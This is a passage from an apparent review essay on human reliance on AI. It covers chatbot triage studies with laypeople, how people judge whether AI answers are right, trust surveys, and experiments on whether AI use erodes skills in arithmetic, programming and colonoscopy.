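Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Their argument is convincing for decisions that depend on measurements already in the record, such as an insulin dose. But nobody has yet shown that a doctor does more harm than good in a first conversation with an ill person.

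### People with symptoms and a chatbot

People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms have to decide what to tell it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well this works in a study of 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined having the symptoms at home. They chose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for every scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

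Three groups of participants each used a different 2024 model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group between August and October 2024.

When given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming one compared with people using the models, or a rate of no more than about 48%.

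The gap was much smaller for the choice of action. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases and people using them in at most 44.2%, about the same as people without a chatbot. This is arguably the more important result, since someone with a bleed in the brain needs to get to hospital whether or not they can name the condition. The models' 94.9% for identifying conditions may overstate how well they did. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer lists were more likely to be marked correct. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

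### Where the exchange broke down

Some of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of these conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participants supplied more symptoms later; in the other nine, they never did. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who left out the severity, location and frequency of the pain, all of which would have pointed to gallstones.

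The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended that someone in the United Kingdom call a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The larger drop in accuracy came after the model had named the right condition. On average, about 69% of conversations contained a relevant condition, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers did. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

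In round numbers, 26 of every 100 right answers in the trial were lost because the model never mentioned the condition, and at least 34 because the user did not adopt it. Press reports have tended to focus on what users failed to tell the model. Users' failure to adopt right answers resembles the under-reliance of the doctors in the 2024 trial, but the causes probably differ. A doctor overrules the model because of a competing opinion, whereas someone with no medical knowledge who receives two or three possible explanations, one of them right, has little basis for choosing between them. One participant relied on the model's tone, explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

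Bean, the paper's lead author, told The Star that users should not have to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. The participants were healthy people reading about symptoms they did not have. People in pain might do better because they can answer questions that a scenario does not cover, or worse because they may be frightened and less able to think clearly.

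### Repeats with newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with members of the public and the models of 2026. Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China has run a larger trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. According to its registry entry, 6,360 participants looked for health information with either a language model or an ordinary internet search. The trial finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to have appeared.

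Most tests of newer models leave out the user. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on written cases, and found that the failure rate depended partly on the format of the question. It also shows that an earlier study's finding that an AI system underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies came from only four cases, each in 16 versions.

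Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and it did badly on different scenarios than people did. A simulation can still be informative if it copies a known human habit. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models were about as accurate in conversation as on written cases (within six points), but their accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patient was biased. Real users do behave this way. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of actual health conversations with chatbots, found that people gave incomplete information and asked leading questions that invite the model to agree.

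Developers have worked on getting models to ask for missing information. OpenAI told The Star in March 2026 that current ChatGPT models were roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the version in the trial, but the earlier rate was low and the new one may be too. At Google, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built a chatbot that asks about the user's situation before it answers. Participants rated it as more helpful and more relevant than an ordinary chatbot, and were willing to wait several turns for an answer. The ratings do not show whether participants had a more accurate idea of what was wrong afterwards.

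Better questions would also address only the smaller of the two losses, because users would still often not adopt the condition the model named. If a new model drew out every symptom and named a relevant condition in 95% of conversations, but users adopted it only half the time, as in the Oxford trial, about 48% of their answers would be right. That is roughly what people achieved without a chatbot. To do much better, the model would have to give a single explanation and clear advice on what to do. Users would probably follow such advice more often, including when it was wrong.

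Alternatively, a chatbot can question the patient and leave the diagnosis to a doctor. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed real patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers checked whether the specialists had simply copied the chatbot's assessments, and found their notes practically indistinguishable from those of specialists who had not received its help. This suggests that the specialists did not rely on the chatbot too much, but their notes would have looked the same if they had ignored it.

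## How people judge whether an answer is right

People who cannot check an answer have to judge it by other signs, such as the confident tone that persuaded one participant in the medical trial. To judge well, they need both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely their confidence in answers matches how often those answers are right. If a well-calibrated person is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers, about 80 of them will be right. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time, someone who gives each of its answers a 70% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers to reject.

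### What a model's explanation conveys

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both abilities in 301 American adults. Each participant read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 (2022) and PaLM 2 (2023) had answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high school to professional exam level, and GPT-4o mini (2024) had answered trivia questions.

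A model assigns a probability to each answer it gives, but chatbot users normally don't see it. The researchers compared these probabilities with participants' estimates of how likely the answers were to be right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for it only 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities therefore helped identify doubtful answers, but the models' explanations conveyed little of this information. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

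Participants also thought the models were more accurate than they were, especially on the multiple-choice questions. Part of this overestimate arose because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the three models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who knew that chatbots usually do better would have been too optimistic about this set. The finding about how well participants told right answers from wrong ones is more reliable, because general optimism raises the estimates for both.

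In further experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34.

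Matching the wording to the model's own probability improved both the calibration and discrimination of participants' estimates. The researchers showed this by reanalysing the existing estimates, keeping only those where the wording a participant had seen happened to fit the probability. Participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because few participants knew enough to replace an answer they doubted. Outside an experiment, a well-placed "I am not sure" could still prompt someone to check a better source.

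UC Irvine (2025) announced the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, and no one seems to have repeated the experiments with newer models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how newer models word their wrong answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, they tested 18 recent models on simple questions and had an AI judge examine the failures. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second judge put the figures at 26%, 10% and 6%. By either count, most wrong answers came without a warning. The researchers did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether a hedge from any of them is a useful sign of error.

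### Explanations for and against an answer

Many chatbots now show some of the reasoning behind an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether seeing this reasoning helps people judge if the answer is right. They gave high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by DeepSeek R1, a model released in January 2025. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different type of explanation.

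| Explanation shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |

In the table, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments for and against. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments both for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

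Each group also made only 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance. The clearest result may be that everyone did poorly. No group judged much more than 60% of the answers correctly, while tossing a coin would get 50% right.

People were poor judges of what helped them. They were most likely to say that the one-sided arguments showed how the AI reached its answer (83%) and least likely to say this of the full reasoning (56.5%). But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards, so they could not have shown how DeepSeek R1 reached its answers.

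Links to sources can reassure people in much the same way. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. The students trusted answers more when they included citations, but felt no need to open the links. Those who did check facts often went to the sources Copilot had used.

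### Success on hard tasks and failure on easy ones

When people see someone do a difficult thing well, they reasonably assume that the person can do easier things of the same kind. If a friend is fussy about other people's grammar, for example, you might expect the friend to write good sentences. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on how people make the same assumption about language models. The assumption works for people because the two skills usually go together, but they may not in a language model.

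*Humanity's First Exam* consists of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, with different names or a different layout. The five best models, which included GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, giving 16 right answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2, in ninth place, scored 74%.

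The 86% is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. It also does not show that people are more reliable. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the best models scored on a single try, and nobody asked them the same question four times.

People and models do worst on different kinds of question. On a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on pictures (84%) and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76%). The 18 models did worst on pictures (83%) and best on mathematics and procedures (98%). Mistakes in seeing, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. A user who double-checks whatever would be hard for a person will therefore check the model's logic, which is usually right, and leave its reading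 of the picture unchecked.

Letting a model reason for longer does not solve this. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort lowered its consistency score by 42 points on mathematics and procedures but by only 3 on pictures.

### Many small chances of error

People also underestimate how quickly small chances of error add up. Suppose that a model writes a report with 20 independent statements, each of which is right with probability 0.97. The chance that all 20 are right is

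0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

If each statement in a report independently had a 97% chance of being correct, almost half of reports with 20 statements would contain at least one error, even though "97% accurate" sounds close to perfect. With 100 statements, fewer than 5% of reports would be free of errors.

Models' errors are not independent. On *Humanity's First Exam*, models that were right about 97% of the time got 16 answers in a row right 86% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have done so only about 60% of the time. The rate was higher because the errors clustered on particular questions, which the models often got wrong at every attempt.

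Spot checks are good at catching a report with many errors but poor at catching a single error, so their usefulness depends on whether errors cluster. If 3% of statements are wrong, a hundred reports of 20 statements contain about 60 errors in total. If those errors are scattered at random, about 46 reports have at least one, and most of those have only one. Checking five statements in a report with one error gives a 25% chance of finding it. If the errors instead cluster in ten reports with six each, the other 90 reports have none, and checking five statements in one of those ten gives an 87% chance of finding an error.

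Asking the same question again in a new chat catches some errors but not others. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model sometimes got right, where a second answer might differ from the first. The other half came from questions it got wrong on all six attempts. Asking another company's model may also fail to reveal an error, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of one spatial question. Many users would not think to ask again. Seymour and colleagues found that students commonly believed the same question would get the same answer later if the sources had not changed.

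### What people conclude from the errors they see

If people expect a model that can do hard tasks to manage easy ones, they should lose more trust in it after a mistake on an easy task than after one on a hard task. Earlier studies found that people judge a system to be less accurate after mistakes on easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people also use the system less after such mistakes in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*.

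In one experiment, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. The experimenters picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think using the tool is worth.

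People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. Bids differed by only about one cent between people who saw errors on easy diagrams and those who saw them on hard ones, which could be due to chance. Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones. They also lowered the bids of people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, but only when there were five errors.

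The result may depend on how easy the errors were to spot. The diagrams appeared in order of difficulty, so participants could see that the tool failed at one end of the range. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if they can learn it. People accept calculators, for example, even though they are only good at arithmetic. Chatbot users rarely see such a clear pattern in their model's errors.

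The bids also fell much less than the tool's record would justify. Someone who expected the success rate to continue, and ignored the risk and effort, would bid 45 cents for the tool that was right nine times out of ten and 25 cents for the one that was right half the time, a difference of 20 cents. The actual difference was 6 cents. Participants had to write their own descriptions, so some may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's. Students in Seymour and colleagues' study similarly tended to blame their own wording when Copilot did not return what they wanted, and a user who does this learns little about the model from its failures.

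### Judging one's own score

Using AI can also make people worse at judging their own work. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) studied people who used ChatGPT-4o to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants also estimated how well they had done, and the researchers promised them extra money for accurate estimates, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

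In *The ChatGPT confidence gap*, people with ChatGPT scored higher than people without it, but they thought they had got about 17 of 20 questions right when they had got about 13. People who think they got about three answers wrong, rather than seven, have less reason to check their work. A second study, with 452 people, gave similar results.

The people who do worst on such tests normally overrate themselves most, which psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. But when people used ChatGPT, they overrated themselves by a similar amount whether they did well or badly. People who knew more about AI judged their own scores less accurately.

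Struggling with a hard problem normally warns people that they could be wrong. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent answers remove this warning, particularly for beginners. This may explain the overestimates, and it would also fit the results of the reasoning puzzles, where wrong advice left people's confidence almost unchanged.

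### Surveys of trust

Survey figures on trust in AI depend heavily on the question. The EBU and BBC report that just over a third of UK adults in a BBC survey said they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries of information, rising to almost half of those under 35. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* gives the figure for all adults as 42%, which does not match the broadcasters' account. YouGov's *Do the British public trust search engine AI summaries?* also reports 42%, but as the share of 2,001 British adults surveyed in February 2025 who found the AI summaries in search results trustworthy, while 35% did not.

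None of the systems that the BBC's survey question could cover deserves complete trust. Journalists had found a significant issue in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. But "summaries of information" also includes summaries of a document that the user supplies, which are usually more accurate, and the survey cannot show which kind respondents had in mind.

Mistakes in AI summaries may not make people trust them less, because people do not blame only the AI. Security Management reports that in the BBC's research, people of all ages held the news source cited in a faulty summary at least partly responsible. A reader who thinks the newspaper got the story wrong has no reason to doubt the next summary.

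Other surveys suggest that people trust AI too little. *What the public wants* reports that only 12% of people are comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by people. But people can be uncomfortable with AI-made news for reasons other than accuracy, such as the loss of journalists' jobs.

### Good answers that people reject

Research that predates chatbots found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes, and judge it more harshly than a human adviser who errs. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. It is compatible with the evidence of over-reliance, because the same person can rely too much on an algorithm or reject it, depending on whether they have noticed an error. The low bids for the diagram tool, even from people who had seen it succeed nine times out of ten, are a mild example of algorithm aversion.

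*Knowing About Knowing* argues that people also reject right answers because they overrate their own knowledge. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants saw the model's answer before giving their own, and chose a different one 18% of the time. In those cases, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Overruling the model did little harm overall, because it was wrong on most of those questions. Participants scored 51% with GPT-3.5's help, and GPT-3.5 alone scored 52%.

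As models improve, more of the answers that people reject are right. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw no explanation rejected about 40% of the right answers. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against an answer than when they saw one-sided arguments, but they also accepted fewer right ones. Seeing both sides still led to more correct judgements overall, because half the answers in the experiment were wrong. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a better model, one-sided arguments would lead to more correct judgements once the model was right more than about 64% of the time. At 95% accuracy, people would judge 72% of answers correctly with one-sided arguments and 67% with both sides. With a model that accurate, arguments against an answer are useful mainly where accepting a wrong answer would do much more harm than rejecting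 a right one, as with the dose of a drug.

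## What happens to people's own skills

People usually need some idea of the right answer to catch a model's error. If relying on a model weakens their ability to catch errors, the work they produce with it may not show the decline, because a better model can make up for a user who catches fewer of its errors.

Researchers give people AI for a while, take it away, and test what they can do alone. A low score can mean that a learner never acquired the skill because they used the model instead of practising. It can also mean that an experienced person has lost a skill through lack of use, which researchers call deskilling. Most of the experiments test learners.

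### Ten minutes of help

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 354 American adults a series of fraction problems. About half had GPT-5, a 2025 model, in a sidebar. The model had already been given each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After twelve problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 667 new participants and ran another version in which 201 people answered practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college admission test.

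| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Effect size | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The effect size (Cohen's d) is the gap in problems solved divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Participants earned the same whether their answers were right, wrong or missing, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying. In the second version of the fractions experiment, the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance.

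The 17-point gap in the first version is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed 26% of those working alone but only 3% of those with GPT-5, who could copy its answers to reach the minimum. The group without AI had therefore lost its weakest members. In the second version, the researchers instead based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before anyone could use the AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

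People without AI more likely did better because they got more practice, which included one of the three final problems, than because the others forgot how to multiply fractions in ten minutes. The instructions may also have contributed, since in the second version the researchers encouraged only the people without AI to use pen and paper and take their time. Boredom or annoyance at losing the sidebar could explain some of the skipping. The experiments are good evidence that people learn less from problems a model solves for them, but weaker evidence that AI makes people less persistent in general.

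### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second fractions experiment, participants who had used GPT-5 reported how they used it. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as participants who never had AI.

Participants chose for themselves how to use the model, so this result may not mean that hints are harmless. Another 12% said they had not used it at all, and they solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the group that never had AI. Neither group used the model, so the difference must be due to chance or to the kind of people who turn down help. The 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers could have the same cause. These groups had similar scores on the initial test, but it contained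 only three easy problems.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 participants solve puzzles in which they put six objects in order using five clues. Two groups could press a button to have a simulated AI that was always right reveal the position of one object, for a small deduction from their score. A third group had no help. The researchers made the deduction larger for one group than the other to influence how often people asked for help. The group with the smaller deduction asked about twice as often.

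All three groups got faster at solving the puzzles alone. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group that had no help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This order fits the idea that help replaces practice, but the differences are small enough that chance could explain them. Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help. After accounting for this, how often they asked made no clear difference. As with the hints, participants chose how long to try first.

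### Programmers learning a new tool

Programmers regularly have to learn new libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library that helps a program do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

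Programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%). The effect size was 0.74, larger than in any of the experiments with fractions or reading. They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all 26 programmers with the assistant finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

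The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill a programmer needs to check a model's work. Programmers without the assistant ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had it. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught people about the library.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers with the assistant into six groups by how they had used it.

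| How the programmer used the assistant | People | Range of group averages on the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 24–39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 24–39% |
| Repeatedly had it find faults or confirm the code | 4 | 24–39% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 65–86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 65–86% |
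| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65–86% |

The programmers who asked only about concepts were the fastest of the three high-scoring groups. Only those who had the assistant write everything finished sooner. Programmers who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it.

The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. The table therefore lists promising habits that someone should test by assigning people to them at random. Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, supported the study, but the main result runs against its commercial interest.

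GPT-4o is a 2024 model that worked through a chat window. Coding agents now need less input from the programmer, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from working with them. That seems likely, but they did not test it.

### Tools that guide the learner

The best evidence that the tool's design matters comes from Bastani and colleagues (2025), who randomly assigned about 1,000 high-school students to practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, students with unrestricted access did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, adds that a third group used a version designed to make them work on the problem instead of giving them the solution. Their practice scores rose by 127%, and they did no worse in the exam than students who had practised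 without AI.

This comparison was randomised, unlike the one between hints and answers, so the students' own choices cannot explain the result. It also shows that practice scores are a poor guide to learning, since the guided group gained a lot in practice but showed no loss and no obvious benefit in the exam.

Some learners have done well even with a tool that writes the answer. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners learned to program with Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote code. Once they lost access to it, they did about as well as beginners who had learned without it. A week later they did slightly better, though that difference could be due to chance. Between uses of Codex they had to modify code by hand, which may have given them the practice that Liu and colleagues' participants missed.

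Trials with students of medicine and related subjects also lean towards a benefit. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 trials of learning aids based on language models, with 955 participants, and found an average gain in knowledge of 0.53 standard deviations. But the tools were so different that this average is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. Results also varied so much that a new trial could be expected to find anything from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88, and the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

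### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known evidence on experienced people comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals track the share of examinations in which each doctor finds at least one. Image-recognition programs, which are not language models, can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

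*Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that AI had deskilled doctors and found one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and counted only the colonoscopies they did without AI. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, when they were using AI for other patients. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

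Nobody assigned doctors or months at random, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have lowered the rate. The most obvious candidate is a change in the mix of patients. In a Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier growths or cancer, but in only 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If 15 in every 100 patients had come from the second group instead of the first, the detection rate would have fallen by 6 points with no change in anyone's skill.

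The Polish drop persisted after statistical adjustment, so such a large shift is unlikely to explain all of it. But adjustment can only account for differences the hospitals recorded. Centres that did not introduce AI in those months would have been a useful comparison, because a similar drop there would have suggested the season or another common cause.

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found growths in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found them in 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before.

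Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, and may have become used to waiting for the program to mark something. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any such habit had time to fade. The experienced Norwegians also found no more with AI than without it, which suggests they had never relied on it much.

The Norwegian results do not rule out a loss, however. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors had also gained about 17 months of practice by the last phase, which might have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

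### Brain activity and surveys

Many articles about AI and thinking cite three studies from 2025, which are weaker evidence than the experiments. The most famous, by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, recorded brain activity while people wrote essays. *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability* (Turner, 2026) reports that participants who wrote with a language model showed lower brain engagement and did worse once they lost the tool. The lower engagement is unsurprising, since the model did part of the work, and it does not show that anyone's ability declined. The poorer performance afterwards is more relevant, but Liu and colleagues list the study among those with small samples.

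Gerlich surveyed 666 people and found that frequent AI users scored worse on critical thinking and handed over more of their thinking to tools. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether the AI use or the weaker critical thinking came first. People who find analysis difficult or dull have more reason to use AI, which could produce the same correlation even if AI had no effect on them.

Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work, and many reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used it. People use these tools partly to save effort, so this finding is weak evidence about their skills. People may also misjudge their own thinking, just as Fernandes and colleagues' participants overestimated their scores when they used ChatGPT.

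Fear of losing skills is common too. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites an American survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried that relying too much on AI would erode their skills. The survey measured their feelings, which may reflect what they have read about the Polish study, but not how well they work.

### Chatbots compared with web search

In *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun of the Wharton business school report seven experiments, with 10,462 participants, that compare learning from a chatbot with learning from a web search. In one, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, 1,104 people learned how to plant a vegetable garden from either ChatGPT or a Google search, and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used ChatGPT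 spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and more like everyone else's.

ChatGPT and Google might have supplied different facts, so another experiment gave 1,979 people the same information as either a summary or a set of linked websites. Those who read the websites again wrote richer advice. People who learned about healthy living from ordinary Google results also wrote richer advice than those who used Google's AI summaries. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that 1,501 readers, who did not know where the advice came from, found the advice based on AI less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

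These experiments are stronger evidence than the surveys or the brain recordings because they used large samples, random assignment and several versions of the task. But Melumad and Yun judged depth of knowledge mainly from the advice participants wrote, and people may know more than they bother to write for a fixed payment. Participants with summaries also spent less time, so they may have learned just as much per minute. A summary may be enough for finding out when to plant tomatoes, but someone who hopes to become a good gardener should probably read the websites.

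### The comparison with calculators

In the 1970s, some teachers had similar fears about calculators, warning that children would be unable to count if the batteries died. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reviews four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. They found that calculators and other computer tools had mostly small to moderate positive effects on learning mathematics, with no general loss of skill. Students gained most when teachers designed lessons around the calculator. Those who practised with a calculator and took the exam without one gained little but did no worse than other students.

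That last result differs from the school experiment with GPT-4, in which students did 17% worse in the exam. One reason may be that a calculator does only the arithmetic, whereas a language model can also work out what to calculate, for example from a photo of a restaurant bill that friends want to split. The calculator results also come from decades of experience, while teachers have had only a few years to design lessons around language models. Voinea and colleagues cite four meta-analyses from 2025 that found benefits from language models in education too, though most of the trials were short and did not test students again later.

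A calculator is almost never wrong if the user enters the right numbers, so people who have forgotten long division can safely use one without checking its answers. Language models do make mistakes, and the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind in the skill they would need to find those mistakes. The history of calculators is therefore more reassuring about tasks where the tool is nearly perfect, or where a program such as Lean can check the result, than about tasks where a person has to check it.

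The reply is right, however, that losing a skill is harmful only if someone still needs it. A programmer who never learns Trio may never need it. Average results can also hide particular losses that people have decided to accept, such as slower mental arithmetic.

People often make the same argument about search engines, but with less evidence. Liu and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people do worse when an aid is unavailable, including 2011 research on how Google affects memory. The Wharton experiments cannot show whether the argument holds for search engines, because they used web search as the baseline for judging chatbots.

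### What a long-term study would have to show

The fractions experiments lasted about 15 minutes and the programming study about an hour, and both tested people immediately afterwards. They cannot show whether the losses add up over years of use or disappear after a day of practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the largest collections of data on AI use contain millions of records but no measure of learning, while the experiments that measure learning have had at most about a thousand participants.

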